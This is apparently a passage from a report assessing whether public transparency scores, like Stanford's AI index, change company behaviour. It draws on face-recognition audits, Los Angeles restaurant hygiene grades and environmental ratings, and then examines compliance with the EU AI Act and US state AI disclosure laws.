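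Amazon shareholders also cited the audit when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to police, the kind of investor pressure Stanford's researchers hope for. In June 2020 IBM left the market, Amazon suspended police use for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law. *Two-Face* credits audits with contributing to IBM's exit. The protests over racial injustice that month are a more immediate explanation, although the audits had given the protesters' demands some technical backing.

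### Fixing a fault and disclosing a secret

The audit's success is only a rough guide to what a transparency index can do, because the audit required a quite different response from companies. Buolamwini and Gebru had found a fault in a product. Customers can easily understand that software misclassifies one in three black women, and would rather buy software that doesn't, but it is harder for them to judge a developer that meets 35 of 100 indicators.

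Fixing the fault was also good for business, because all three companies reduced their overall error rates while narrowing the gaps between groups. Ece Kamar, a researcher at Microsoft, described improving the classifier as mainly a technical challenge that better data and more careful measurement could help to meet. Engineers could do most of that work. By contrast, a developer that publishes its sources of training data doesn't get a better model, and it may give useful information to a competitor or to someone preparing a lawsuit, a risk that more engineers can't remove.

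A fix also tends to last, because a company has no reason to make its classifier worse again, whereas it has to decide what to disclose about each new model. And a company can't easily refuse this kind of audit, since anyone with an account can test a product that is on sale.

The analogy works better for the parts of an index that deal with oversights, or with tests that a company could run and publish at little risk, and it works worst for training data. In 2017 none of the three face recognition companies described the data behind its classifier. Microsoft and IBM later said that more varied data had helped them improve, but gave few details of what it contained. IBM did release a separate collection of a million faces for other researchers. The pictures came from Flickr users who had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset, so releasing them exposed IBM to criticism it could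 otherwise have avoided.

Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a US House committee that without such disclosure nobody could assume companies' private datasets were more diverse than the public ones. By then IBM and Microsoft had been selling their improved products for about a year.

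## Restaurant grades and environmental ratings

Buolamwini and Gebru could test face recognition software themselves, but they had no power over the companies that sold it. Restaurant inspectors, by contrast, can enter any kitchen and close a dirty one, and in some places the restaurant must post its grade at the door. Los Angeles County adopted this system in 1998, and its apparent success became the best-known evidence that publishing scores works, though researchers have since disputed the most important finding. Environmental ratings are a useful second case because a private organisation rated companies without having any legal power over them.

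### Los Angeles puts grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later Los Angeles County voted to make restaurants display hygiene grades, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers did not normally see the results. Under the rule, inspectors issued a card after each visit, with an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Below 70, the card showed the numerical score instead of a letter.

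Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, analysed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. The average score rose from about 75 to about 90, but most of the increase came from changes in the scoring rules, as with the fall in Stanford's average in 2025. New rules in July 1997 added about eight points, and a revision in March 1998 added about two more. They attribute 4.4 points to the compulsory display of grades.

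Jin and Leslie could separate these effects because the changes happened at different times. The county's 88 cities could also decide when, or whether, to make display compulsory. Where it was still optional, scores rose by 3.25 points. But every restaurant received a card at its next inspection, so they had no ungraded restaurants to compare with over the same months. The television report may have frightened some owners into cleaning up even without the cards.

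The evidence about customers is stronger, because inspectors visited at random times and restaurants still waiting for a card could serve as a comparison group. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Once restaurants had to display their cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by 0.7% at those with a B and fell by 1% at those with a C.

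### The dispute over food-borne illness

Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie also examined hospital admissions. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive disorders in Los Angeles rose by 2.9%. Using both the rest of the state and the other disorders as comparisons, they estimated that compulsory grades had reduced admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. They calculated that customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole decrease, so restaurants must have become cleaner.

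This result was influential. The book *Full Disclosure* treated restaurant grading as a model for other transparency policies. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted grades. In 61% of the policy debates they identified, officials and commentators had cited the fall in illness.

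Ho and colleagues at first accepted the result. While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in King County, which includes Seattle, they found that hospital admissions fluctuated too much to reveal even a 20% effect reliably. To find out why Los Angeles had looked so different, they extended the hospital data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009 and collected the illness reports that doctors and laboratories must send to the authorities. These reports far outnumber admissions. Los Angeles had about 1,700 confirmed salmonella cases a year in the late 1990s, but only about 213 hospital admissions for the disease.

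The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California, including Los Angeles, just before the original study period, while Northern California largely escaped. The main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Jin and Leslie started in 1995 and compared Los Angeles with the whole state, so they partly measured the end of the outbreak.

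Neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, is a useful comparison. The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998, the year Los Angeles introduced grades, the rate fell by 20% there and by 41% in Orange County.

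Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its policy, so a sound method should have shown no effect. But the original method showed admissions falling by 24% to 27%, the same as in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues also found a flaw in the calculation. Jin and Leslie had assumed that, outside Los Angeles, admissions for food-borne illness and for other digestive disorders followed the same trend. But food-borne admissions fell by about 17% in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, while other digestive admissions rose by 8% or 9% in both, so the grades had no visible effect. The original method replaced Southern California's two trends with a single average, a fall of about 5%, which made food-borne admissions in Los Angeles seem to have fallen unusually far and other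 digestive admissions seem to have risen unusually fast. The method counted both gaps as an effect of the grades and produced an estimated reduction of about 24%.

After this correction, the estimated effect of compulsory grades still depends on the comparison group. Grades appear to reduce admissions by about 18% relative to the rest of California, but the estimate is zero relative to the rest of Southern California. The 18% estimate falls to about 10%, too small to distinguish from chance, when Ho and colleagues include campylobacter, the other leading cause of bacterial food poisoning.

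That estimate of zero, however, has a margin of error of about 20% in either direction. Ho and colleagues removed the evidence for a health benefit, but the grades could still have had a substantial one. In an earlier version of the paper, they acknowledge that their improved methods lack the statistical power to detect even large effects.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state, but agree that the difference is clear only in comparison with central and northern California. They suggest this may be because the Los Angeles grades also led to improvements elsewhere in Southern California.

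*Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) argues that an immediate effect is unlikely. The region around Los Angeles covers more than 55,000 square miles, and its decline in illness began in 1994. Inspectors also needed months to visit the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles, yet the supposed benefit appeared across the region in the first quarter of 1998. Data from 1993 and 1994 show that hospital admissions in Los Angeles were already following a different path from those in the north, which makes the north a poor comparison.

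The outbreak is the much better explanation. Handan-Nader and Ho designed the King County trial to have an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in illness, and it also found no evidence of a health benefit. Some advocates of grading have nonetheless relied on the Los Angeles result. For example, CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, a guide for local policymakers, cites a 13.1% decrease in hospital admissions there.

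### Inflated grades

The dispute also weakens the evidence that kitchens became cleaner, because Jin and Leslie relied mainly on the hospital data to answer the suspicion that inspectors had become more lenient. That suspicion was reasonable because scores were spread smoothly before the cards, but afterwards an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie think the most plausible explanation is that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short.

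Some of the improvement was probably real. Inspectors deducted 19% fewer points for building faults, such as inadequate ventilation or too few lavatories. They can't easily ignore these faults, because a colleague might notice them at the next visit. But better ventilation doesn't show that staff wash their hands or keep food cold.

Grades in other cities were also questionable. In *Fudging the nudge* (2012), Ho found inflated grades in San Diego and considered New York's grades unreliable because scores varied so much between inspectors. The Transparency Policy Project mentions both problems, though it also repeats the disputed claim that hospital admissions fell.

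A B grade can cost a restaurant money, so inspectors face more pressure to be generous when grades matter more. Stanford's scorers face much less pressure because a single point rarely matters to a developer. If governments bought only from companies above a certain score, companies just below it would complain to the scorers more.

### How companies respond to environmental ratings

KLD Research & Analytics rated companies for investors who wanted to avoid polluters and other businesses they considered irresponsible. When KLD expanded its ratings, hundreds of companies received an environmental rating without asking for one. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) used this expansion as a natural experiment. Its results therefore don't depend on volunteers, unlike those from Stanford's comparison of newcomers with returning developers.

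*Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007), an earlier draft covering more than 650 companies, reports that companies with a poor first rating later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did. The biggest improvements came from poorly rated companies that could improve cheaply. Chatterji and Toffel argue that a poor rating threatens a company's standing with investors, regulators and local communities, but that the company is more likely to act if it has inexpensive ways to reduce pollution.

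Because the study compared poorly rated companies with others, a general fall in pollution can't explain the result. Regression to the mean is harder to rule out, because a poor rating may follow an unusually bad year. The expansion doesn't remove this problem. Although KLD chose when to rate a company, the company's past record determined the rating.

Two findings make luck a less likely explanation. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that the problems KLD recorded, which it called "concerns", summarised companies' past environmental performance fairly well, so a poor rating usually reflected more than one bad year. Luck also wouldn't produce larger improvements at companies with cheap ways to improve, unless those companies also had the worst records. Chatterji and Toffel expected the heaviest polluters to have the cheapest improvements available, so luck may still explain part of this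 difference.

*Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of KLD's ratings from the early 1990s. The researchers concluded that a favourable rating led companies to reduce their later performance. If poor ratings lead companies to improve and good ones lead them to do less, ratings will move companies towards the middle without necessarily raising the average by much. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even if ratings had no effect.

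Ratings can also affect companies that haven't been rated. Sharkey and Bromley (2015) found that unrated companies changed their behaviour as KLD rated more of their peers, but only in heavily regulated industries. Managers may have expected their companies to be rated next. Comparing rated with unrated companies can therefore underestimate the effect of ratings. Comparisons with the companies Stanford first rated in 2024 may have the same problem.

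KLD recorded companies' environmental "strengths" as well as concerns, but Chatterji and colleagues found that strengths did not accurately predict companies' pollution or their violations of environmental rules. A company could have improved its rating by adding strengths without polluting less, just as an AI developer can gain points on a transparency index by describing a policy it already has. The finding doesn't prove that companies gamed the ratings this way.

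### Which conditions hold for AI

These studies suggest that scores work best when people see a simple signal when they are choosing, customers can switch, improvements are cheap and inspection is credible. Nobody has tested these conditions separately. The restaurant evidence is also much clearer about customers' behaviour than about hygiene.

Los Angeles restaurants had hygiene scores before 1998, but customers responded only when the scores appeared as letter grades in the window. Online display has a similar effect. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco to post hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores, and a prominent warning reduced them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning also became less likely to receive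 another.

Stanford's total score is just as simple, but it appears on a research website rather than where people subscribe to a chatbot or businesses choose a model. It is also less useful to most of these customers, so AI transparency scores meet this condition only for the few professional buyers who look them up.

Diners can also switch easily, because another restaurant is usually nearby. Some AI customers can switch too, especially businesses that reach models through a programming interface, but a customer who needs the most capable model has few alternatives. None of the studies of AI indices reports a customer leaving a developer because of a low transparency score. KLD wrote its environmental ratings for investors, which shows that the pressure doesn't have to come from customers, but somebody has to be able to penalize a company for a low rating.

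Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that restaurants had stronger incentives to stay clean if they belonged to a chain or depended on repeat customers. Posted grades still led to a significant improvement in hygiene, which suggests that concern for reputation had not been enough on its own. That finding doesn't rely on the disputed hospital result, though lenient inspectors could have exaggerated the improvement.

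AI scores best meet the condition that improvement be easy. Restaurants could correct many violations quickly, and the gain in their scores had reached its full size by the second quarter of 1998. An AI developer can likewise publish its usage policy easily, which fits the large gains in policy scores in 2024. Training data and technical details are riskier to disclose, so developers may never release them in response to an index.

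The comparison with restaurant grades is weakest on inspection. Restaurant inspectors see the kitchen for themselves, and even their grades became inflated. Stanford's researchers can check whether a company has answered a question, but usually not whether the answer is true, as with the inconsistent figures that the AI company Writer gave for its training computation.

AI developers can also refuse to take part, as many restaurants do when display is voluntary. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of inspections in Maricopa County, Arizona, led to an online grade after the county introduced voluntary grading. Customers don't always treat a missing grade as a bad sign. Where display was optional in Los Angeles, revenue did not differ measurably between restaurants with an A and those with a B or a C. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers assumed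 a restaurant without a grade card was still waiting for its inspection. A developer that declines to prepare a report may benefit from the same misunderstanding.

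## When disclosure becomes law

An index that led to a disclosure law could change far more than its own scores suggest, because developers can't lawfully refuse to comply the way they can ignore Stanford's questions. The Stanford team says its index has influenced legislation in Europe and the United States. Disclosure laws have begun to apply in both places, so there is some early evidence of what companies publish when they have to.

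### Whether the index influenced the laws

Wan and colleagues write that policymakers incorporated the 2023 index into the transparency requirements of the EU AI Act and into the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress. They cite no source, and neither claim is easy to confirm.

The EU's most important public disclosure requirement, that developers publish a summary of their training data, predates the index. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 included a narrower version, covering only copyrighted material, four months before the first scores came out. The index could still have influenced details that lawmakers settled later that year. Showing this would require an official document or a drafter's account that traces a provision to one of the index's indicators.

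The timing fits the American bill better, because Representatives Donald Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced it two months after the index's first edition. But the bill would have left the Federal Trade Commission to decide what developers must report, so its drafters had less reason to copy particular indicators. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes the bill as building on reporting requirements in a presidential order of October 2023. The bill has not become law, so any influence the index had on it has not yet affected companies.

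Bommasani and colleagues also compared their 100 indicators with the transparency requirements in six government policies. Overlap between the two shows that researchers and governments care about similar subjects. It doesn't show that one copied the other, because the researchers drew their indicators from existing studies of AI that officials could also have read.

Other groups also claim credit for the European rules. Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for open access to knowledge, proposed its own design for the training data summary. It says in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the official template follows the proposal's categories of data sources. Stanford's 2025 indicators use similar categories because Wan and colleagues aligned them with the EU template.

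Rishi Bommasani, one of the leaders of the index, was also one of 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way for developers to comply with the Act. This gave him a direct way to bring ideas from the index into the Code. But his involvement doesn't show that the companies' scores persuaded any official, since he had also published other research on foundation models and wrote the Code with 12 other people.

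The Code also could not require more than the Act, which mandates little public disclosure. The Code therefore only encourages companies to consider publishing what they document for regulators.

Two of the index's leaders, Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, have since criticised the results of this kind of policymaking. They co-wrote *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) with a group that included Daniel Ho, who re-examined the Los Angeles restaurant grades. The paper argues that current data transparency policies often fall short of their aims because they take too little account of research on effective disclosure.

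The Stanford team has therefore probably influenced policy through its expertise, and its precise definitions may have helped. It is much less clear that publishing a ranking contributed, because the team could have offered the same definitions without scoring companies.

### What the laws require, and who sees it

A law can require disclosure to the public, to a regulator or to customers. Stanford's index gives credit only for public disclosure. The table shows what some of the main laws require.

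| Law | Public | Regulators | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training data | Technical documentation | Documentation for building on the model |
| California AB 2013 | Information about training data | – | – |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework | Incident reports within 15 days | – |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | – |

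The EU AI Act requires developers to document a model's energy use in technical documentation for regulators. A company could comply fully without publishing this information, and so still score nothing for energy on Stanford's index. The Act's documentation for customers may formalise what some developers already did in private, since several had told the Stanford team that they shared more with customers than with the public.

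Free and open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Their developers must still publish the training data summary and have a copyright policy.

The EU duties began on 2 August 2025, nine days after the European Commission published its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). A developer must publish the summary by the time it puts a model on the EU market, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. For models already on sale by that August, developers have until August 2027.

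The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The American laws are narrower. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and from 2028 will also require annual independent audits, which no other state does, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could verify companies' answers, which Stanford's researchers usually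 can't do.

California's AB 2013 is closer to the European requirement. It requires developers to disclose 12 categories of information about the data used to train any generative AI system released since January 2022. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that it took effect on 1 January 2026, three days after xAI sued to overturn it as unconstitutional.

### Compliance before and after the threat of fines

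Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin have looked for the European summaries since the duty began. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that they had found only four by late January 2026, plus a similar document from Microsoft that did not mention the law. They searched specifically for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, and found none. Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required.

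In March, leading developers had still published nothing to assess, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press.

Five days after fines became possible, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that many more developers had complied. By early December, the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries, and all six companies above had published at least one.

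The rise from four to 80 exaggerates the change, because developers released more models during the year and the researchers may have become better at finding documents. Microsoft accounts for 20 of the 80, and some of those cover models it released in 2023, whose summaries aren't due until 2027. But neither additional models nor better searching explains the change at the six leading companies, since the researchers had already looked for their summaries in January.

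Gemini 3 Pro allows a before-and-after comparison of one company's disclosure about one model. In late 2025, Google described the training data only in broad terms in the model card, which Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized. Google later published a summary for the model. OpenAI and Mistral also added summaries for GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3, which they had released before the January search.

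Stanford published no new edition during these months, so the law is a much better explanation than the index. The threat of fines seems to have mattered more than the legal duty, although companies may have needed part of the first year to prepare.

The table compares the AI Accountability Lab's list with companies' 2025 results on Stanford's 17 indicators for acquiring data and describing its properties. The grades are for transparency and cover only the summaries the researchers have evaluated.

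| Company | Stanford points, 2025 (of 17) | EU summaries found | EU summaries missing | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 17 | 0 | 4 | – |
| AI21 Labs | 11 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Writer | 9 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 0 | C |
| Google | 4 | 2 | 14 | C+ |
| Alibaba | 3 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Anthropic | 3 | 9 | 6 | C to C+ |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 1 | 0 | D+ |
| Amazon | 2 | 1 | 1 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 1 | 7 | 4 | C+ |
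| Midjourney | 0 | 1 | 0 | D |
| Mistral | 0 | 5 | 2 | C |
| xAI | 0 | 2 | 0 | C to C+ |

The three companies that told Stanford the most about their data have no summary on the list, while the three that told it nothing have all published one. xAI, for example, did not prepare a report for Stanford, declined to sign the Code's chapter on transparency and sued California over a similar law, but still published summaries in Europe.

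IBM had given Stanford detailed answers about an earlier model, and it released information about its Granite 4.0 models and their data in its own format, so its absence doesn't mean that it became secretive. But a company that discloses information in its own format may not have done what the law requires. The AI Accountability Lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and at least one model on it, Writer's Palmyra X5, came out before August 2025 and so may not need a summary until 2027. AI21 Labs and Alibaba appear on neither list, so their zeros are weak evidence about whether they complied.

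Chinese developers also responded, though later. In early August, the AI Accountability Lab found a summary from only one of them, Minimax. By December, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had published summaries too. Several Chinese companies had declined to take part in Stanford's 2025 index, but access to the European market gives them a stronger reason to disclose than a place in an American ranking does.

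Overall, the share of summaries the researchers could find fell slightly, from 66% in August (39 found and 20 considered missing) to 63% in December (80 found and 46 considered missing). According to the AI Accountability Lab, the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance with this duty. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, a separate matter from training data.

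Most smaller developers show little visible reaction to the AI Act. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models and datasets. Only about 1,500 items mentioned the Act, out of more than four million description pages, one million discussions and 73 million records of changes. Most statements about compliance said who was responsible for it but didn't explain how anyone had achieved it. This is weak evidence of non-compliance, because the Act's duties don't apply to most of what people share there and a developer can comply without naming the law.

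### How informative the summaries are

Blankvoort and colleagues grade each summary on up to 242 questions, such as whether the developer gives its contact details or names its datasets. The summary earns full, half or no credit on each question, and important questions count for more. The grades cover transparency (how clear, complete, consistent and accurate the summary is) and usefulness (whether readers can find, understand and act on it).

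None of the 13 companies in Stanford's 2025 index has received more than a C+ for either. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have each received a D+ for usefulness. Smaller developers such as Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France received the best grades.

The AI Accountability Lab gives several reasons for the low grades. The template asks developers which websites they collected data from, but in August no developer had named any. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but not which version, so a publisher couldn't tell whether its pages were included. Some, including Mistral, did not identify the programs they use to collect pages, and website owners need that information to block them.

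Other answers were too vague to use. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. In its earlier document on Phi-4, Microsoft answered a question about its training data by writing that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page, separate from its model documentation. Google wrote a single summary for a family of models, which may explain why so many of its models appear to lack one.

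A low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law, because the researchers treat optional questions as compulsory to reward companies that go further. One person scored each of the first summaries and a second checked the result with them, which is a weaker safeguard than two people scoring independently, as at Stanford. The method also leaves out questions that don't apply. Bria AI received an A+ for usefulness without having to reveal much, because it trained its image model only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information.

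The template is part of the problem. Open Future had proposed requiring exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, but the AI Office accepted broad ranges. Blankvoort and colleagues found that the template's open-ended questions led developers to answer in very different ways, which made the summaries harder to compare.

California's AB 2013 has also produced at least one disappointing disclosure. The commentary *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues that Anthropic's disclosure obviously misses the spirit of the law. The author makes this criticism despite being fairly sympathetic to AI companies on copyright and disliking parts of the law.

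Europe's rules for social media show that a more specific law can produce better information. Bommasani and colleagues describe how voluntary transparency reports spread from six technology companies in 2012 to 88 by 2021, after which few new companies joined and X stopped updating its reports. The EU's Digital Services Act then required large platforms to report specific figures. X had to reveal that it had more than 2,000 content moderators whose main language was English, but at most two each for Polish, Dutch and several other European languages. Numbers like these are much easier to understand and compare than a statement that a company used "publicly available data".

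### Safety frameworks and the Hiroshima reports

California's SB 53 has had less opportunity to show an effect. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all published safety frameworks before it came into force, mostly after promising governments that they would. The law should stop them from withdrawing the frameworks, but it evidently did not stop four of them from weakening their pledges to pause development.

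New rules can also change what a framework covers. Wan and colleagues point out that Google added harmful manipulation to its framework, a danger that the EU's Code of Practice had listed as a systemic risk. The Code seems to have led to this disclosure.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a reporting scheme with no penalties or scores. It grew out of the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to take part when the scheme launched in February 2025.

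Anthropic and Microsoft did not prepare reports for Stanford that year, so some companies may be more willing to answer questions when nobody ranks the answers. But the OECD's questions are also easier, because they are mainly about how companies manage risks, which a company can describe without revealing how much computing power it used or where it got its data. Companies may also be more willing to accept an invitation from governments than one from academics. The scheme therefore can't show how much Stanford's ranking discourages companies from taking part.

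### How the laws affect later scores

Wan and colleagues expect the EU's training data requirement to raise scores from the 2026 edition onwards. They did not expect an effect in 2025, because the Code appeared midway through their work and the Commission could not yet impose fines. Their prediction is plausible, since the duty applies whether or not a company has signed the Code, and companies earned few points for training data in 2025.

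However, the increase could be modest. Companies earned an average of 4.5 of the 17 points in the table above, so even if every company earned all 17, the overall average would rise by only about 12.5 points, from 41 to 53. The actual increase should be much smaller because the template requires little information about licensed data, doesn't require companies to let outsiders examine their datasets, and allows vague answers that may not meet Stanford's standard. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer also had most of these points already.

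Any such rise would be weak evidence on whether the index itself changes companies. A better test would compare indicators on subjects the law covers with indicators on subjects it doesn't. Computing power is convenient for this because the EU does not require companies to publish it, and they earned 26% of the points on it in 2025, the same as for the 17 data indicators. Suppose companies earn 46% for data and 31% for computing power in the next edition. The general trend would then explain about five of the 20 points gained on data, and the law up to 15. Only the five-point rise in computing power could reflect the index, and other pressures might explain that too.

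This test assumes that disclosure about the two subjects would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It might not have, because companies withhold information about data partly for fear of copyright lawsuits, and information about computing power mainly to protect trade secrets. A law can also affect disclosure about subjects it doesn't cover. A company that already has to prepare a public document might add other facts with little extra work, or its lawyers might decide to publish only what the law requires.

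Comparing companies that a law covers with those it doesn't is harder, because the EU rules apply to any company that offers its models in the EU. Comparing companies that signed the Code of Practice with those that didn't is not a good substitute. Signatories scored 11.2 points higher in 2025, but the researchers doubt that the Code had affected scores by then, and the gap shrinks to about four points without IBM. New York's revenue threshold could allow a better comparison from 2027, though companies above it will be much larger than those below.

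The EU's deadlines allow a fairer comparison, because until August 2027 the same company can have newer models that need a summary and older ones that don't. Stanford's index scores only one model per company, so it can't be used for this comparison. The AI Accountability Lab's list covers many models from each developer, so it could show whether companies also describe the data behind older models before they have to. Microsoft has already done so for several of its Phi models.
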